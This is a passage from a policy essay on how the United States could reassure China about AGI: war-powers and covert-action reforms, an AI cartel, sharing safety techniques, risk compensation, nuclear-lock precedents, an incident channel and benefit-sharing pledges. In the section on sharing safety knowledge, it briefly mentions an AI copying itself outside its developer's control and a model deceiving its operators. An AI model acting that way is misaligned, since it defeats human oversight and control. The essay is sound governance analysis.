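A promise not to commit aggression would depend on what counts as aggression, and against whom. The United States partly justified its 2025 bombing of Iran's nuclear facilities as helping to defend another country, and it could justify an attack on China as a defense of Taiwan in the same way. Such a promise also would not stop the United States from using threats to get what it wanted, since a government with a decisive advantage might not need to strike. If it were possible to build weapons that physically could not strike first, they would make such promises stronger.

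China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first is the best-known promise of this kind. On October 16, 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China declared that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons under any circumstances, and it has repeated the pledge ever since. For decades its forces gave foreigners some reason to believe it. China had few weapons and was thought to keep most warheads apart from their missiles, which is poor for a surprise attack but adequate for retaliation.

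China still pledges not to use nuclear weapons first, as the Soviet Union did in 1982 before Russia dropped the promise in 1993. But the Pentagon estimates that China's arsenal grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024, and China has built hundreds of new missile silos. American officials now put less weight on the pledge, although China may only be trying to ensure that it could retaliate. Similarly, a rival would probably believe a no-first-strike policy for AGI while American forces were plainly unable to carry out such a strike, and start to doubt it as they became able to.

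### Making it harder to strike in secret

A president can cancel a policy as easily as adopt one, so Patell and Guest also propose bringing more people into the decision through changes in three areas of American law and practice.

The Special Access Program is a set of security rules for the Pentagon's most sensitive information about weapons and operations. New weapons derived from AI would probably fall under these rules. Congress normally receives reports on the programs, but the secretary of defense can waive some of this reporting, so that only the leaders of the defense and intelligence committees and a few of their staff learn the details. The Pentagon could bar waivers for AI-derived weapons, or Congress could forbid them by law. The Pentagon could also send its under secretary for policy, who helps oversee the programs, to diplomatic talks, so that foreign officials would hear assurances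 from someone who knew what the United States was building.

A rival would still see nothing of the programs. It would have to trust that more members of Congress knew about them and that those members would object to a plan for domination. Deciding which weapons the rule covered would also be hard, because if engineers use AI for most of their work, almost every new weapon is derived from AI.

The law on war powers leaves another gap. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have long ordered limited attacks without asking it, and government lawyers have supplied the justification, as they did for Libya in 2011. The Justice Department concluded in 2018 that air strikes on Syria were not war in the constitutional sense, and the Trump administration took a similar view of its 2025 strikes on Iran, though some members of Congress disagreed. The War Powers Resolution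 would not stop a quick first strike either, since it lets the president report to Congress up to 48 hours after an attack begins.

Congress could require the president to consult it before using force against another state, or to obtain its consent. Consultation would let members object. Requiring consent would be a much stronger limit, because a disarming strike depends on surprise and a vote in Congress would warn the target. A president who attacked without that consent would be breaking the law as well as a promise. But bills to reform war powers failed in Congress in 2014, 2021 and 2023. Patell and Guest think a narrow requirement to consult would be more likely to pass than a requirement for consent or a bill that also covers arms exports and national emergencies.

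Covert action is the last area. In American law, this means an attempt to influence conditions abroad while hiding the government's role, and it could include AI-enabled sabotage or propaganda. The president must normally tell the congressional intelligence committees before a covert action begins. There are three exceptions:

- In extraordinary circumstances, the president may tell only the "Gang of Eight," who are the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two intelligence committees.
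- The president may give no advance notice at all, and must then inform the committees "in a timely fashion," a phrase that Congress and the White House have interpreted differently.
- After 180 days, the president may continue to keep the full committees uninformed by telling the Gang of Eight that the extraordinary circumstances persist.

Congress could replace "timely" with a fixed deadline, abolish the 180-day exception and require notice to the armed services and foreign affairs committees when a covert action amounts to a use of force. These reforms would be useful, but the committees still could not veto a covert action, and members who learned of one in secret could not easily bring public pressure against it. The reforms would therefore probably reassure a rival less than a law requiring consent to a first strike.

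### The risk of advertising a weapon

Special rules for AI-derived weapons could alarm rivals in the same way as a badly worded promise, by suggesting that American laboratories were close to building something important. Patell and Guest worry particularly that changes to the autonomous weapons directive might look like evidence of secret advances. They still expect the benefits to outweigh this risk, because such rules are much weaker evidence of a coming decisive advantage than of some lesser new weapon.

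In the earlier example, an assurance that made abuse seem less likely cut state B's estimate of the danger of domination from 12.5 to 8.75 percent. B still put the chance that a decisive advantage was possible at 50 percent. If announcing the assurance raised B's estimate of that chance to 75 percent, the estimated danger would rise to about 13 percent, and B would be more afraid than before the assurance. The announcement would backfire if it raised B's estimate of that chance above about 71 percent.

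Washington could reduce the problem by adopting general rules. A law requiring consent for any first strike, by any means, would reveal nothing about AI. The government could also give assurances on a routine occasion. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 provides for an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee in the Pentagon, whose duties include proposing guardrails against the misuse of advanced AI. Patell and Guest suggest that the government could use the committee's work to reaffirm respect for sovereignty or rule out first strikes.

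### Limits that a rival cannot observe

A rival would also find it hard to tell whether the United States was keeping to these limits. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control for two reasons. Military and civilian AI look much the same, so a government can disguise one as the other. AI is also used throughout the economy and most of the armed forces, so an inspector who looked closely enough to tell them apart would learn much more than that.

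An inspector at a nuclear power plant can check whether anyone is diverting fuel and will learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft. But to check a limit on military AI, an inspector might need to see a system's algorithms, its training data and how its owners use it. That could expose weaknesses in the country's defenses and the commercial secrets of its companies.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to make other weapons harder to identify as well. Someone could convert a crop-monitoring drone network into one that finds targets, perhaps in hours, because most of the change is in software. Warships usually have recognizable features, such as crew quarters, but an AI-steered cargo ship could carry missiles and look like any other cargo ship.

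The Soviet biological weapons program is an extreme case of what can happen when nobody can check compliance with a ban. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, prohibits developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons but includes no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its program. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Foreign governments learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the program in 1992.

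The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the Soviet Union's Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were secretly continuing their weapons work, as the Soviets were. The United States got little credit for its restraint because a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. A government that kept its AGI out of offensive weapons might also fail to convince its rivals.

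### An AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe see some hope, because governments can choose to make military technology easier to recognize. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while space rockets stayed above ground and used liquid fuel. This made the two kinds of rocket easy to tell apart, although neither government did it to help arms control.

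One proposal is an "AI cartel," a small group of leading states and companies that would set common standards for military AI. Members might put a cryptographic watermark in every military system, run the systems on special chips, or develop them on networks cut off from civilian ones. They could also require military systems to explain their decisions in terms that people can check. Regular audits would check members' compliance. Countries outside the group would have to adopt the standards before they could buy advanced military AI from members, just as countries that want nuclear technology must accept the conditions of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

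Companies would have commercial reasons to join. Governments are large customers and could buy only from firms that met the standards. Firms also prefer to join a system that will exist with or without them. The American chemical industry, for example, supported the Chemical Weapons Convention when it could have lost $600 million a year from being excluded. Governments can also do part of the work, as they do with customs checks on diamonds under the Kimberley Process, which is meant to keep stones that finance wars off the market.

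The cartel would make military AI systems easier to recognize, so that governments could later agree on limits and check them. It would not forbid any use of AI itself. The standards are only examples, and some have an obvious weakness. A watermark can prove that a system is military, but a government that wanted to cheat would leave it off, so a missing watermark does not prove that a system is civilian.

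Vaynman and Volpe say their plan works only if three conditions hold. Being first to AGI must not give a state a huge opportunity to eliminate its adversaries. A state must not gain a large or lasting advantage by disguising its weapons. And the rules must not expose company secrets whose disclosure would weaken a country's position. The first condition rules out the danger that makes assurances about AGI seem necessary. Rivals need less reassurance if no state can gain a decisive advantage, but the temptation to cheat may be too great for any cartel if one can.

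The plan also assumes that private companies will continue to lead, that the United States and China will stay roughly level, and that outsiders will soon hear of any breakthrough. A secret national AGI project would undermine the first and third assumptions. The cartel is therefore better suited to today's competition over military AI than to a race between governments for AGI. It could still help if the leading states set it up before any of them started such a project, because the habit of separating military systems would make a later project harder to hide.

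### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States and China have made one joint declaration that limits the military use of AI. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government accepted inspections or penalties, and they did not define "control."

The missing definition matters because a president might formally decide to launch while relying entirely on an AI system's warning of an attack. Henry and Shattuck warn in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*, their report on an October 2025 conference at the University of Pennsylvania, that a person who receives too much output from AI systems and tends to trust it "becomes a rubber stamp." The Pentagon prefers the phrase "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force to "meaningful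 human control," arguing that no such standard of control exists for weapons without AI. The conference recommended a stricter rule of keeping AI out of nuclear systems altogether and writing this into military doctrine and purchasing.

The Lima statement is nonetheless more believable than most promises that can't be enforced, because each government has reasons to keep it. No leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake or to take the decision away from him. The United States had already committed in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keeping a human "in the loop." A promise not to dominate a rival is harder to believe, because a government that broke it might gain a great deal. The statement is therefore a useful start to talks about military AI, but weak evidence that the two countries could trust each other with AGI.

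### What American practice tells rivals

Mueller's rule that foreign observers believe actions over words also applies to declarations. Chinese officials can compare any American declaration with what the US military did with AI in 2026. Vaynman and Volpe recommend separate development paths for military and civilian AI, but the Pentagon's May agreements on classified networks brought the two closer together.

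The June memorandum's rule against companies disabling or modifying military AI without approval may worry rivals more. Any military would want this rule, since a supplier that can switch off a weapon in wartime is a serious weakness. But a company's power to refuse also limited what the government could do with AI, whatever the president intended. If the government removes such private limits without adding public ones, rivals can rely only on its word.

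A government might have adopted all of these measures whether it was preparing for conquest or only to defend itself. The 2025 strikes on Iran make an American declaration of defensive purpose harder to believe, because the United States used force, without a vote in Congress, to stop an adversary from developing a dangerous technology. A law requiring such a vote before any first strike would give China better evidence of American intentions than another declaration would.

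## Sharing safety techniques with rivals

If the United States teaches a rival a technique for keeping AI under human control, the rival benefits at once, and Washington cannot take the knowledge back. A rival that relies on an American declaration has to wait to see whether the United States keeps its word. The usual argument for sharing is that an AI that escaped control in a Chinese laboratory would endanger Americans too. Critics answer that the same knowledge could help China build stronger systems or encourage it to build them sooner.

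### What a government could share

A national AGI project would probably produce five kinds of safety knowledge that a rival could use:

- **Warnings of incidents:** reports that an AI system has caused serious harm or nearly done so, for example by copying itself outside its developer's control.
- **Security practice:** ways of protecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run the model.
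- **Evidence that a model is dangerous:** test results or demonstrations showing, for example, that a model deceives the people who operate it.
- **Evaluation methods:** tests of what a system can do and how it behaves.
- **Alignment techniques:** ways of training a system to act as people intend.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) rates several areas of cooperation by how far work in each would advance the most capable AI, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or create an opening for sabotage. Protocols, which are agreed procedures and standards such as those for reporting incidents and protecting weights, rate "minimal" on all four dangers because drafting them mostly means writing down what both sides already know. Evaluations carry somewhat more risk. Bucknall and colleagues do not rate alignment techniques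 or evidence of danger separately, so those two entries in the table are estimates.

| Knowledge, from least to most useful for building stronger AI | Help to a rival | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings of incidents | Minimal | Bucknall and colleagues' rating for protocols |
| Security practice | Minimal, if limited to general standards | Bucknall and colleagues' rating for protocols |
| Evidence that a model is dangerous | Small for a summary, larger for the full method | Estimate, from the overlap with evaluations |
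| Evaluation methods | Minimal to moderate | Bucknall and colleagues' rating for evaluations |
| Alignment techniques | Possibly large | Estimate, from past techniques |

Evaluation methods can help a rival improve its systems, because testers look for ways to get the best possible performance out of a system. Researchers found, for example, that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. A good test of a dangerous ability also lets anyone who wants that ability measure their progress. Unlike tests for false or biased answers, tests for skill with biological weapons or cyberattacks also require specialized knowledge that governments keep secret.

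Alignment techniques come last because an AI that does what people want is also more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Bucknall and colleagues cite it as a safety technique that also improved performance, and it helped turn language models into products that ordinary people could use. If American researchers found a reliable way to make AGI follow instructions, that method would be as valuable to the Chinese army as to a Chinese safety laboratory.

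The low rating for security practice does not account for some of the access the United States would lose by helping China secure its models. Poor security in Chinese laboratories helps American spies, and it would also help anyone who planned to sabotage the laboratories. Better security would, however, make the models harder for criminals and terrorists to steal.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical help and concentrate on risk management protocols and incident reporting, which are close to the top of this ranking. But Bucknall and colleagues compare the dangers of cooperation and leave its benefits for later research. Sharing protocols carries little risk partly because they contain little that is new, and neither protocols nor incident reports will teach a laboratory how to control its AI. The hardest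 decision for the United States would therefore be whether to share alignment techniques, which might do the most to prevent an accident.

American and Chinese researchers already share a good deal of safety knowledge. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American AI safety researchers' foreign co-authors have most often been based in China since 2017, though most American papers in the field have no foreign author. A national project could reverse this sharing by classifying work that companies and universities would otherwise have published. An offer to share safety techniques might then only restore access that the project's own secrecy had removed.

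### Why a state might want its rival to be safe

An AI that could copy and improve itself without permission might spread from any country to all the others. Bucknall and colleagues argue that a state could reasonably share a technique that prevented this, as long as sharing it revealed no commercial or military secrets. Accidents could also start a war. If a Chinese military system malfunctioned and disrupted American satellites, the United States might mistake it for an attack.

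Xi Jinping said in September 2026 that AI must stay "always under human control," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Sarah Kreps told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that acting together is very difficult because they also value AI for competing with each other.

The benefit also depends on whether the rival would use what it received. A laboratory in a hurry may ignore a technique that slows its work or makes its model less capable. The techniques most worth sharing for this reason are those with the smallest drawbacks, but they are also the most likely to tempt the laboratory to go faster.

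### Risk compensation

People sometimes respond to a safer activity by taking more risks, which economists call risk compensation. Drivers who wear seatbelts may drive a little faster, for example, though seatbelts still save lives overall. Competition can make the effect stronger. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built a mathematical model of this effect, which Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains. Competitors in the model choose between safety and performance. A new safety technique makes any given system less dangerous, but it also makes a more powerful and riskier system worth building, because the builder might beat its rivals with it.

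Suppose a state trails in the race to AGI and can work at a careful or a fast pace. The careful pace gives it a 40 percent chance of winning and a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster. The fast pace raises these chances to 60 and 20 percent. If the state counts victory as a gain of 100 and a disaster as a loss of 200, the careful pace is worth 40 − 4 = 36 and the fast pace 60 − 40 = 20, so it chooses the careful pace. Its rival then offers it a technique that reduces the risk of disaster by the same proportion at both paces.

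| Technique | Value of careful pace | Value of fast pace | Choice | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 20 | Careful | 2% |
| Removes 50% of the risk | 38 | 40 | Fast | 10% |
| Removes 95% of the risk | 39.8 | 58 | Fast | 1% |

The weaker technique makes a disaster five times as likely because the state speeds up. The state also speeds up with the stronger technique, but that technique removes so much risk that everyone is still safer than before. With these numbers, a technique that removes less than about 44 percent of the risk helps a little, because the state does not change its pace. One that removes between about 44 and 90 percent does harm, and one that removes more than 90 percent helps even though the state speeds up.

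The result is different for a state that is already reckless. If it valued victory at 300, perhaps because it expected the winner to destroy it, the fast pace would be worth 140 and the careful pace 116. It would choose the fast pace even without help, so a technique that removed half the risk would cut the chance of disaster from 20 to 10 percent. Modeling Cooperation similarly argues that safety improvements may do the most good when companies care little about safety and have already pushed performance as far as they can, because they can't respond by pushing it further. A government that worries about risk compensation should therefore worry less about sharing with its most reckless rivals.

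The example exaggerates the danger by allowing only two speeds. A state that could speed up slightly would probably lose only part of the safety benefit. Modeling Cooperation accepts that safety improvements can increase total risk in the model but considers this "highly unlikely" in practice, because it requires restrictive assumptions. One is that the improvement works at every level of performance, as it does in the example. A technique that worked on today's systems but failed on much stronger ones would give a laboratory less reason to race ahead, if the laboratory knew it would fail.

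The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) predicts that a state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, tends not to use a risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile state that is close behind will use it anyway. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people who fell behind in a simulated AI race chose unsafe development more often and reacted to what their opponents had just done. But these were individuals playing a game, whereas a state's decisions involve generals, regulators and company executives who may disagree about how much risk to take.

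Lower risk may also keep a race going longer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms face a common risk of disaster and can go on racing forever only when that risk is low. A shared technique that made AGI development somewhat safer could therefore remove one reason for both countries to slow down.

Evidence of danger has the opposite effect. Suppose the state in the example wrongly believed that the fast pace carried only a 5 percent risk. It would value that pace at 50 and choose it. Proof that the real figure was 20 percent would make it slow down, without giving it any new technique to exploit. But China might suspect that an American warning was a trick to delay it, so the United States would have to provide enough detail for Chinese scientists to reproduce the result. That detail might reveal how the model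 works and how advanced it is. A rival might give up if it learned it was far behind, or take greater risks to win if it learned it was close.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

The United States faced a similar choice over permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without a code. President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962, when officials worried that a rogue officer or an ally might use one without permission. The United States also had reason to want locks on Soviet weapons, because an unauthorized Soviet launch would have killed Americans. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, discussed the locks in a public speech, partly in the hope that Moscow would take similar precautions.

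The United States then shared basic designs for the locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, who draw on *Keep your enemies safer*, a 2024 article by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Both governments could see the benefit of preventing an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

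Ding's study of such transfers emphasizes the technology as well as the politics. A government can pass on a simple idea in a speech or a diagram. A complicated system is harder to share because its builders know things they have never written down, so they have to work closely with the people who will use it. That requires trust between experts and gives each side more chances to learn the other's secrets. Political will may therefore be enough for a simple transfer but not for a complicated one.

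The later history of the locks fits this argument. American engineers built newer versions deep inside the warhead so that a thief could not bypass them, and explaining them would have revealed much about the weapon's design. The Clinton administration refused China's request for help with such locks in the early 1990s for that reason. After 2001 the United States spent about $100 million on training, fences and detection equipment to help Pakistan protect its nuclear weapons and materials, but withheld the locks. Pakistani officials, for their part, feared that American equipment might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

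Cooperation went further when scientists had time to get to know one another. In the 1990s specialists from American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together to secure nuclear material at sites across the former Soviet Union. American and Chinese laboratories began similar exchanges, but these stopped at the end of the decade after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapon designs. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that China had come late to civil nuclear safety and security and was eager to learn. In 2016 the two countries opened a joint nuclear security center outside Beijing. NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, although NTI brought experts from both countries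 together at the center in July 2026.

The nuclear precedent best supports sharing techniques early and in a simple form. A general method for detecting deception in an AI system could be shared in a paper, as the early locks were in a diagram. A method that worked only with detailed knowledge of how an American laboratory trains its best model would be more like the later locks, and Washington would probably refuse to share it. Finished software from the United States would also raise the same suspicion that Pakistan had. Bucknall and colleagues propose developing joint verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find hidden flaws, an approach that could work here too.

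The comparison is limited because a better alignment technique may make an AI more capable, while a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. It is also hard to tell how much the American designs contributed to Soviet safety, because the Soviet Union had its own reasons to keep its weapons under central control and built its own locks. Risk compensation is possible even with locks, since a government that trusts them may spread its weapons more widely among its forces.

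### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to regular talks on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. US and Chinese officials had held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in 2024. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) describes the results as modest. The most significant was the statement on human control of nuclear weapons later that year.

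The White House called the new talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue," using Trump's preferred name for AI. Their purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits," according to a fact sheet quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The fact sheet also announces a bilateral channel for "SI incidents" but doesn't define an incident. At talks before the summit, the United States had proposed something slightly more specific, an alert system for incidents that threaten national security.

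ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry published a one-page statement with few details. According to the article, China and the US will set up a communication mechanism for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. The ministry also announced a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces.

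These terms oblige the governments to do very little beyond talk and set up the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The announced terms do not require either side to share evaluation methods, alignment techniques or evidence about its own models, and they set no penalty for silence. The White House expected the next exchange by November 2026. The September announcements are evidence that the governments planned to meet, but they cannot confirm that the meeting took place.

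A stronger commitment could resemble the treaty that followed the Chernobyl accident. Soviet officials said nothing in public about the explosion in April 1986 until radiation set off alarms at a Swedish power plant two days later. Within months, governments had drafted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires a country to report an accident at a nuclear plant if the radiation could cross its borders and affect another state. The report must give the accident's time, place and nature. A comparable agreement on AI would have to define an incident and set a deadline for reporting it. It would be harder to enforce, because an AI that escaped from a Chinese laboratory might leave no trace that other countries could detect.

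A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A laboratory that has an accident may also hide it from its own government, which then cannot warn anyone else. A national project might be better at passing on warnings than a private company, since the officials who received the report would also control the channel, but they would have more military secrets to protect.

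The White House has set limits on what it wants from the talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance," and Trump had said earlier that month that "whoever wins with AI wins." Neither remark rules out exchanging warnings, but they suggest that the administration sees the channel as a way to make the competition less dangerous. China has little reason to read it as a sign that the United States has stopped trying to win.

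### Sharing as evidence of intentions

Sharing safety techniques improves safety more than it builds trust. An American government that planned to dominate China would still not want a Chinese AI to escape control and harm Americans, so it too would have a reason to share. In Patell and Guest's game, a gift of knowledge is a sunk cost, which an aggressive state would accept at least as readily as a restrained one. The history of the nuclear locks supports this. The United States shared the designs while it was rapidly building up its missile force, and Soviet leaders had no reason to feel safer from an American attack.

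Sharing safety techniques could even make a rival more afraid. If American scientists showed China how to keep a powerful AI under control, they would also show that they could control their own. A Chinese leader who had doubted that Washington could direct an AGI would then have more reason to think that Washington could use one against China.

The exchange may still help in less direct ways. RAND concludes from the history of the locks that contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation, and people who have spent years comparing test results may find it easier to agree on inspections. An offer to share something the United States would rather keep, such as a valuable alignment technique, would also be somewhat better evidence of its present leaders' good intentions than an incident report, because it would help a competitor.

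Sharing techniques in return for restraint could bind the two sides more firmly than giving them away. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race in which the leader keeps passing older discoveries to the laggard as long as the laggard does no research of its own. If either side breaks the deal, both return to racing. The leader has a reason to keep sharing, since the laggard stays close enough to threaten to catch up. Regular cash payments would not work as well, because the leader could stop paying once the laggard had fallen too far behind to race. Accidents would also be less frequent, because only the leader would experiment and it would share only what it had already tested.

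A deal in which the leader shares technology and the laggard agrees not to race can depend on the size of the gap between them. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. At one discovery behind, the laggard would rather race, and at three or more, the leader would rather stop sharing. The model covers technology in general, and safety techniques alone might be worth too little to a laggard to persuade it not to race. The deal also ends when the leader reaches the decisive breakthrough, which it does not share. The laggard can then no longer threaten to catch up, and the deal does not protect it from what the leader does next.

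## Pledges to share the benefits

A government could promise a rival state part of the wealth, medicine and technology that its AGI project produced if the rival stopped racing, or at least left the project alone. The promise would be meant to make losing the race tolerable. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) explains that this might work because a state that believes the promise may gain more by cutting its own AI spending and collecting its share than by entering a risky race that only one side can win.

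In the earlier example of states A and B, B would lose 20 by attacking and 100 by being dominated, so it waited as long as the risk of domination was no more than 20 percent. Suppose A now promises benefits worth 10 to B, which B will receive only if A leaves it independent. B then waits as long as the risk is no more than about 27 percent. If B thinks there is only an even chance that A will deliver them, the limit falls to about 24 percent. A pledge can make an uncertain rival somewhat more willing to wait, but it would have to be enormous to offset a high risk of domination.

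### What a government could share

Dennis and colleagues divide benefit sharing into three kinds: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. The table adds discoveries and ownership, which raise different problems.

| Form | What the rival gains | Military use | How easily the giver can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Better software, research and public services | Considerable, unless the provider restricts what the model will do | At once if the model runs on the provider's computers, never if the rival has a copy |
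| Computing capacity | The means to train and run its own AI | High | At once if the rival rents it, hardly at all if the rival has the chips |
| Discoveries such as medicines | Longer lives and new industries | Usually low, though some biology is dangerous | Impossible after publication |
| A share of revenue | Money to spend as it likes | Indirect, since money can pay for weapons | At the next payment |
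| Ownership or votes | Income and a say in decisions | Low | Only by breaking or changing the project's rules |

Access to models is the easiest benefit to control, because the provider can keep the model on its own computers, refuse dangerous requests and watch how people use it. In January 2025 the makers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not offer them in China, so access would have been a real change. But the US government could shut down a Chinese hospital system that depended on an American model whenever it wished. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could let others come to rely on its AI and then threaten to cut them off unless they changed their policies. Sudden withdrawal could also leave a country worse off than if it had refused the offer. Access might therefore give a rival a new reason to be afraid.

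Computing capacity is more useful to the rival and more dangerous to the giver, because the same chips can run a hospital's software or help design a weapon. Renting out the capacity through the cloud reduces the danger, since the provider can look for signs of a large training run and end the service if it finds them.

Nobody can take back a discovery once it has been shared. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes how the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. After the surgeon Jan Palfijn published a similar device in 1723, forceps became standard medical equipment within a decade. A published cure for a disease would be the most dependable benefit an AGI project could provide. But because the United States could not withdraw the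 cure, it could not use it to reward China's continued good behavior unless the project kept producing new cures.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, even if they did not help to create it. This is hard to combine with a bargain between governments, because a cancer patient in Chengdu has the same claim to a new drug whether or not Beijing has stopped a training run. One answer would be to share lifesaving discoveries with everyone and make only money, computing power and commercial access depend on what governments do.

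### Which proposals include adversaries

Most of the literature on benefit sharing is about poorer countries and possible partners. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), for example, treats shared technology as a way to persuade states that are not at the forefront of AI to join an agreement. Dennis and colleagues mention rivals only briefly. They write that if the United States became extremely dominant, it might conditionally share some benefits with competing states to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. They expect this to be riskier and politically harder than sharing with other countries.

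In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposes that the United States offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with China and other adversaries. It would also promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would accept a nonproliferation regime, which would mean giving up their own superintelligence projects. Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to build a lead of perhaps two years first, and the United States to make the offer once it is clear that it "will decisively win." He thinks an earlier treaty would be too unstable, because a lead of a few months might be decisive and either side could restart its program in secret.

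The offer takes up only a few sentences, and Aschenbrenner does not specify the benefits, their size or who would enforce the deal. He intends it partly to prevent a last-ditch attempt to sabotage the American project. But he expects a tremendous temptation to strike first in the short period before one side gains a permanent lead. An offer made only once victory is clear could come after China has already decided to act. If Washington published its terms years earlier, China could at least consider them before it became desperate.

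Forethought's design for an international project is much more specific. A country that stayed outside would be "in good standing" if it kept to the project's limits on training and had not attacked any members. China could qualify. The project would reserve 10 percent of its shares for countries in good standing, with half divided equally among them and half by population. These countries could also buy cheap, restricted access to the project's models and trade in AI products. A country that lost its good standing would lose all these benefits.

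If every country qualified, China would receive about 0.9 percent of the shares, because it has about 17 percent of the world's people. If the project made a profit of $5 trillion a year and paid all of it out, China would get about $45 billion, or roughly a quarter of 1 percent of its present national income. No great power would give up advanced AI for that. The right to trade in AI products could be worth far more, so the plan depends mainly on China's fear of exclusion.

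China could also join as an ordinary member and buy some of another 23 percent of the shares. But even if it bought them all, the founding members would hold 67 percent, just over the two-thirds majority required for the most important decisions. Those include amending the treaty and judging whether an outside country is in good standing. The United States would hold 52 percent, so it would need most of the other founders to agree. China's best protection against a broken promise would therefore be the reluctance of countries such as Japan and Canada to help break it.

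Two other proposals would give China more than an American promise to share benefits. *Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, recommends giving rivals some power over the most capable systems as well as a share of the benefits. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes Plan A, a verified agreement between the United States and China to slow down, be open about their work and spread AI widely. Under this plan, companies in several countries would continue developing AI slowly, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). China would have less need to trust an American promise of benefits, because its own companies would still be producing them.

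### Why the promise weakens with success

In Aschenbrenner's deal, China would give up its project first and receive most of the benefits later. By then China would depend on the United States to keep its promise, but it could no longer catch up, and the United States would have little reason to fear it. China would notice missing benefits at once, which makes this promise easier to check than one about secret weapons. However, it might have no way to respond.

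Companies have faced a similar temptation. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent, which was easy to promise when large profits were only a possibility. As the company grew more valuable, it moved to drop the cap to attract investors.

On the other hand, economic growth from AGI could make promises to share benefits easier to keep. Growth that made a fine too small to deter a country from breaking its promise would also make a fixed payment easy to afford, so a promise of benefits may survive a shift in power better than a promise backed by a fine. A pledge to share a percentage of revenue lacks this advantage because the payment grows with the economy. Rich countries also often fail to pay even small amounts. In 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues, only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the United Nations target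 of spending 0.7 percent of national income on foreign aid.

A government is more likely to keep sharing benefits if it still gets something in return, which is why Mueller says rewards should be ongoing and conditional. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he adds that the agreement should leave each side with as little as possible to gain by breaking it.

### A staged exchange

The United States and China could follow this rule by splitting one large bargain into many small ones. In each six-month stage, China would keep its training runs below an agreed size, and the United States would supply rented computing power, access to models and regular payments. Each side could stop at the next stage if the other cheated, provided it could detect the cheating. The table uses invented values.

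| In each stage | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Value of what it receives | 10 | 8 |
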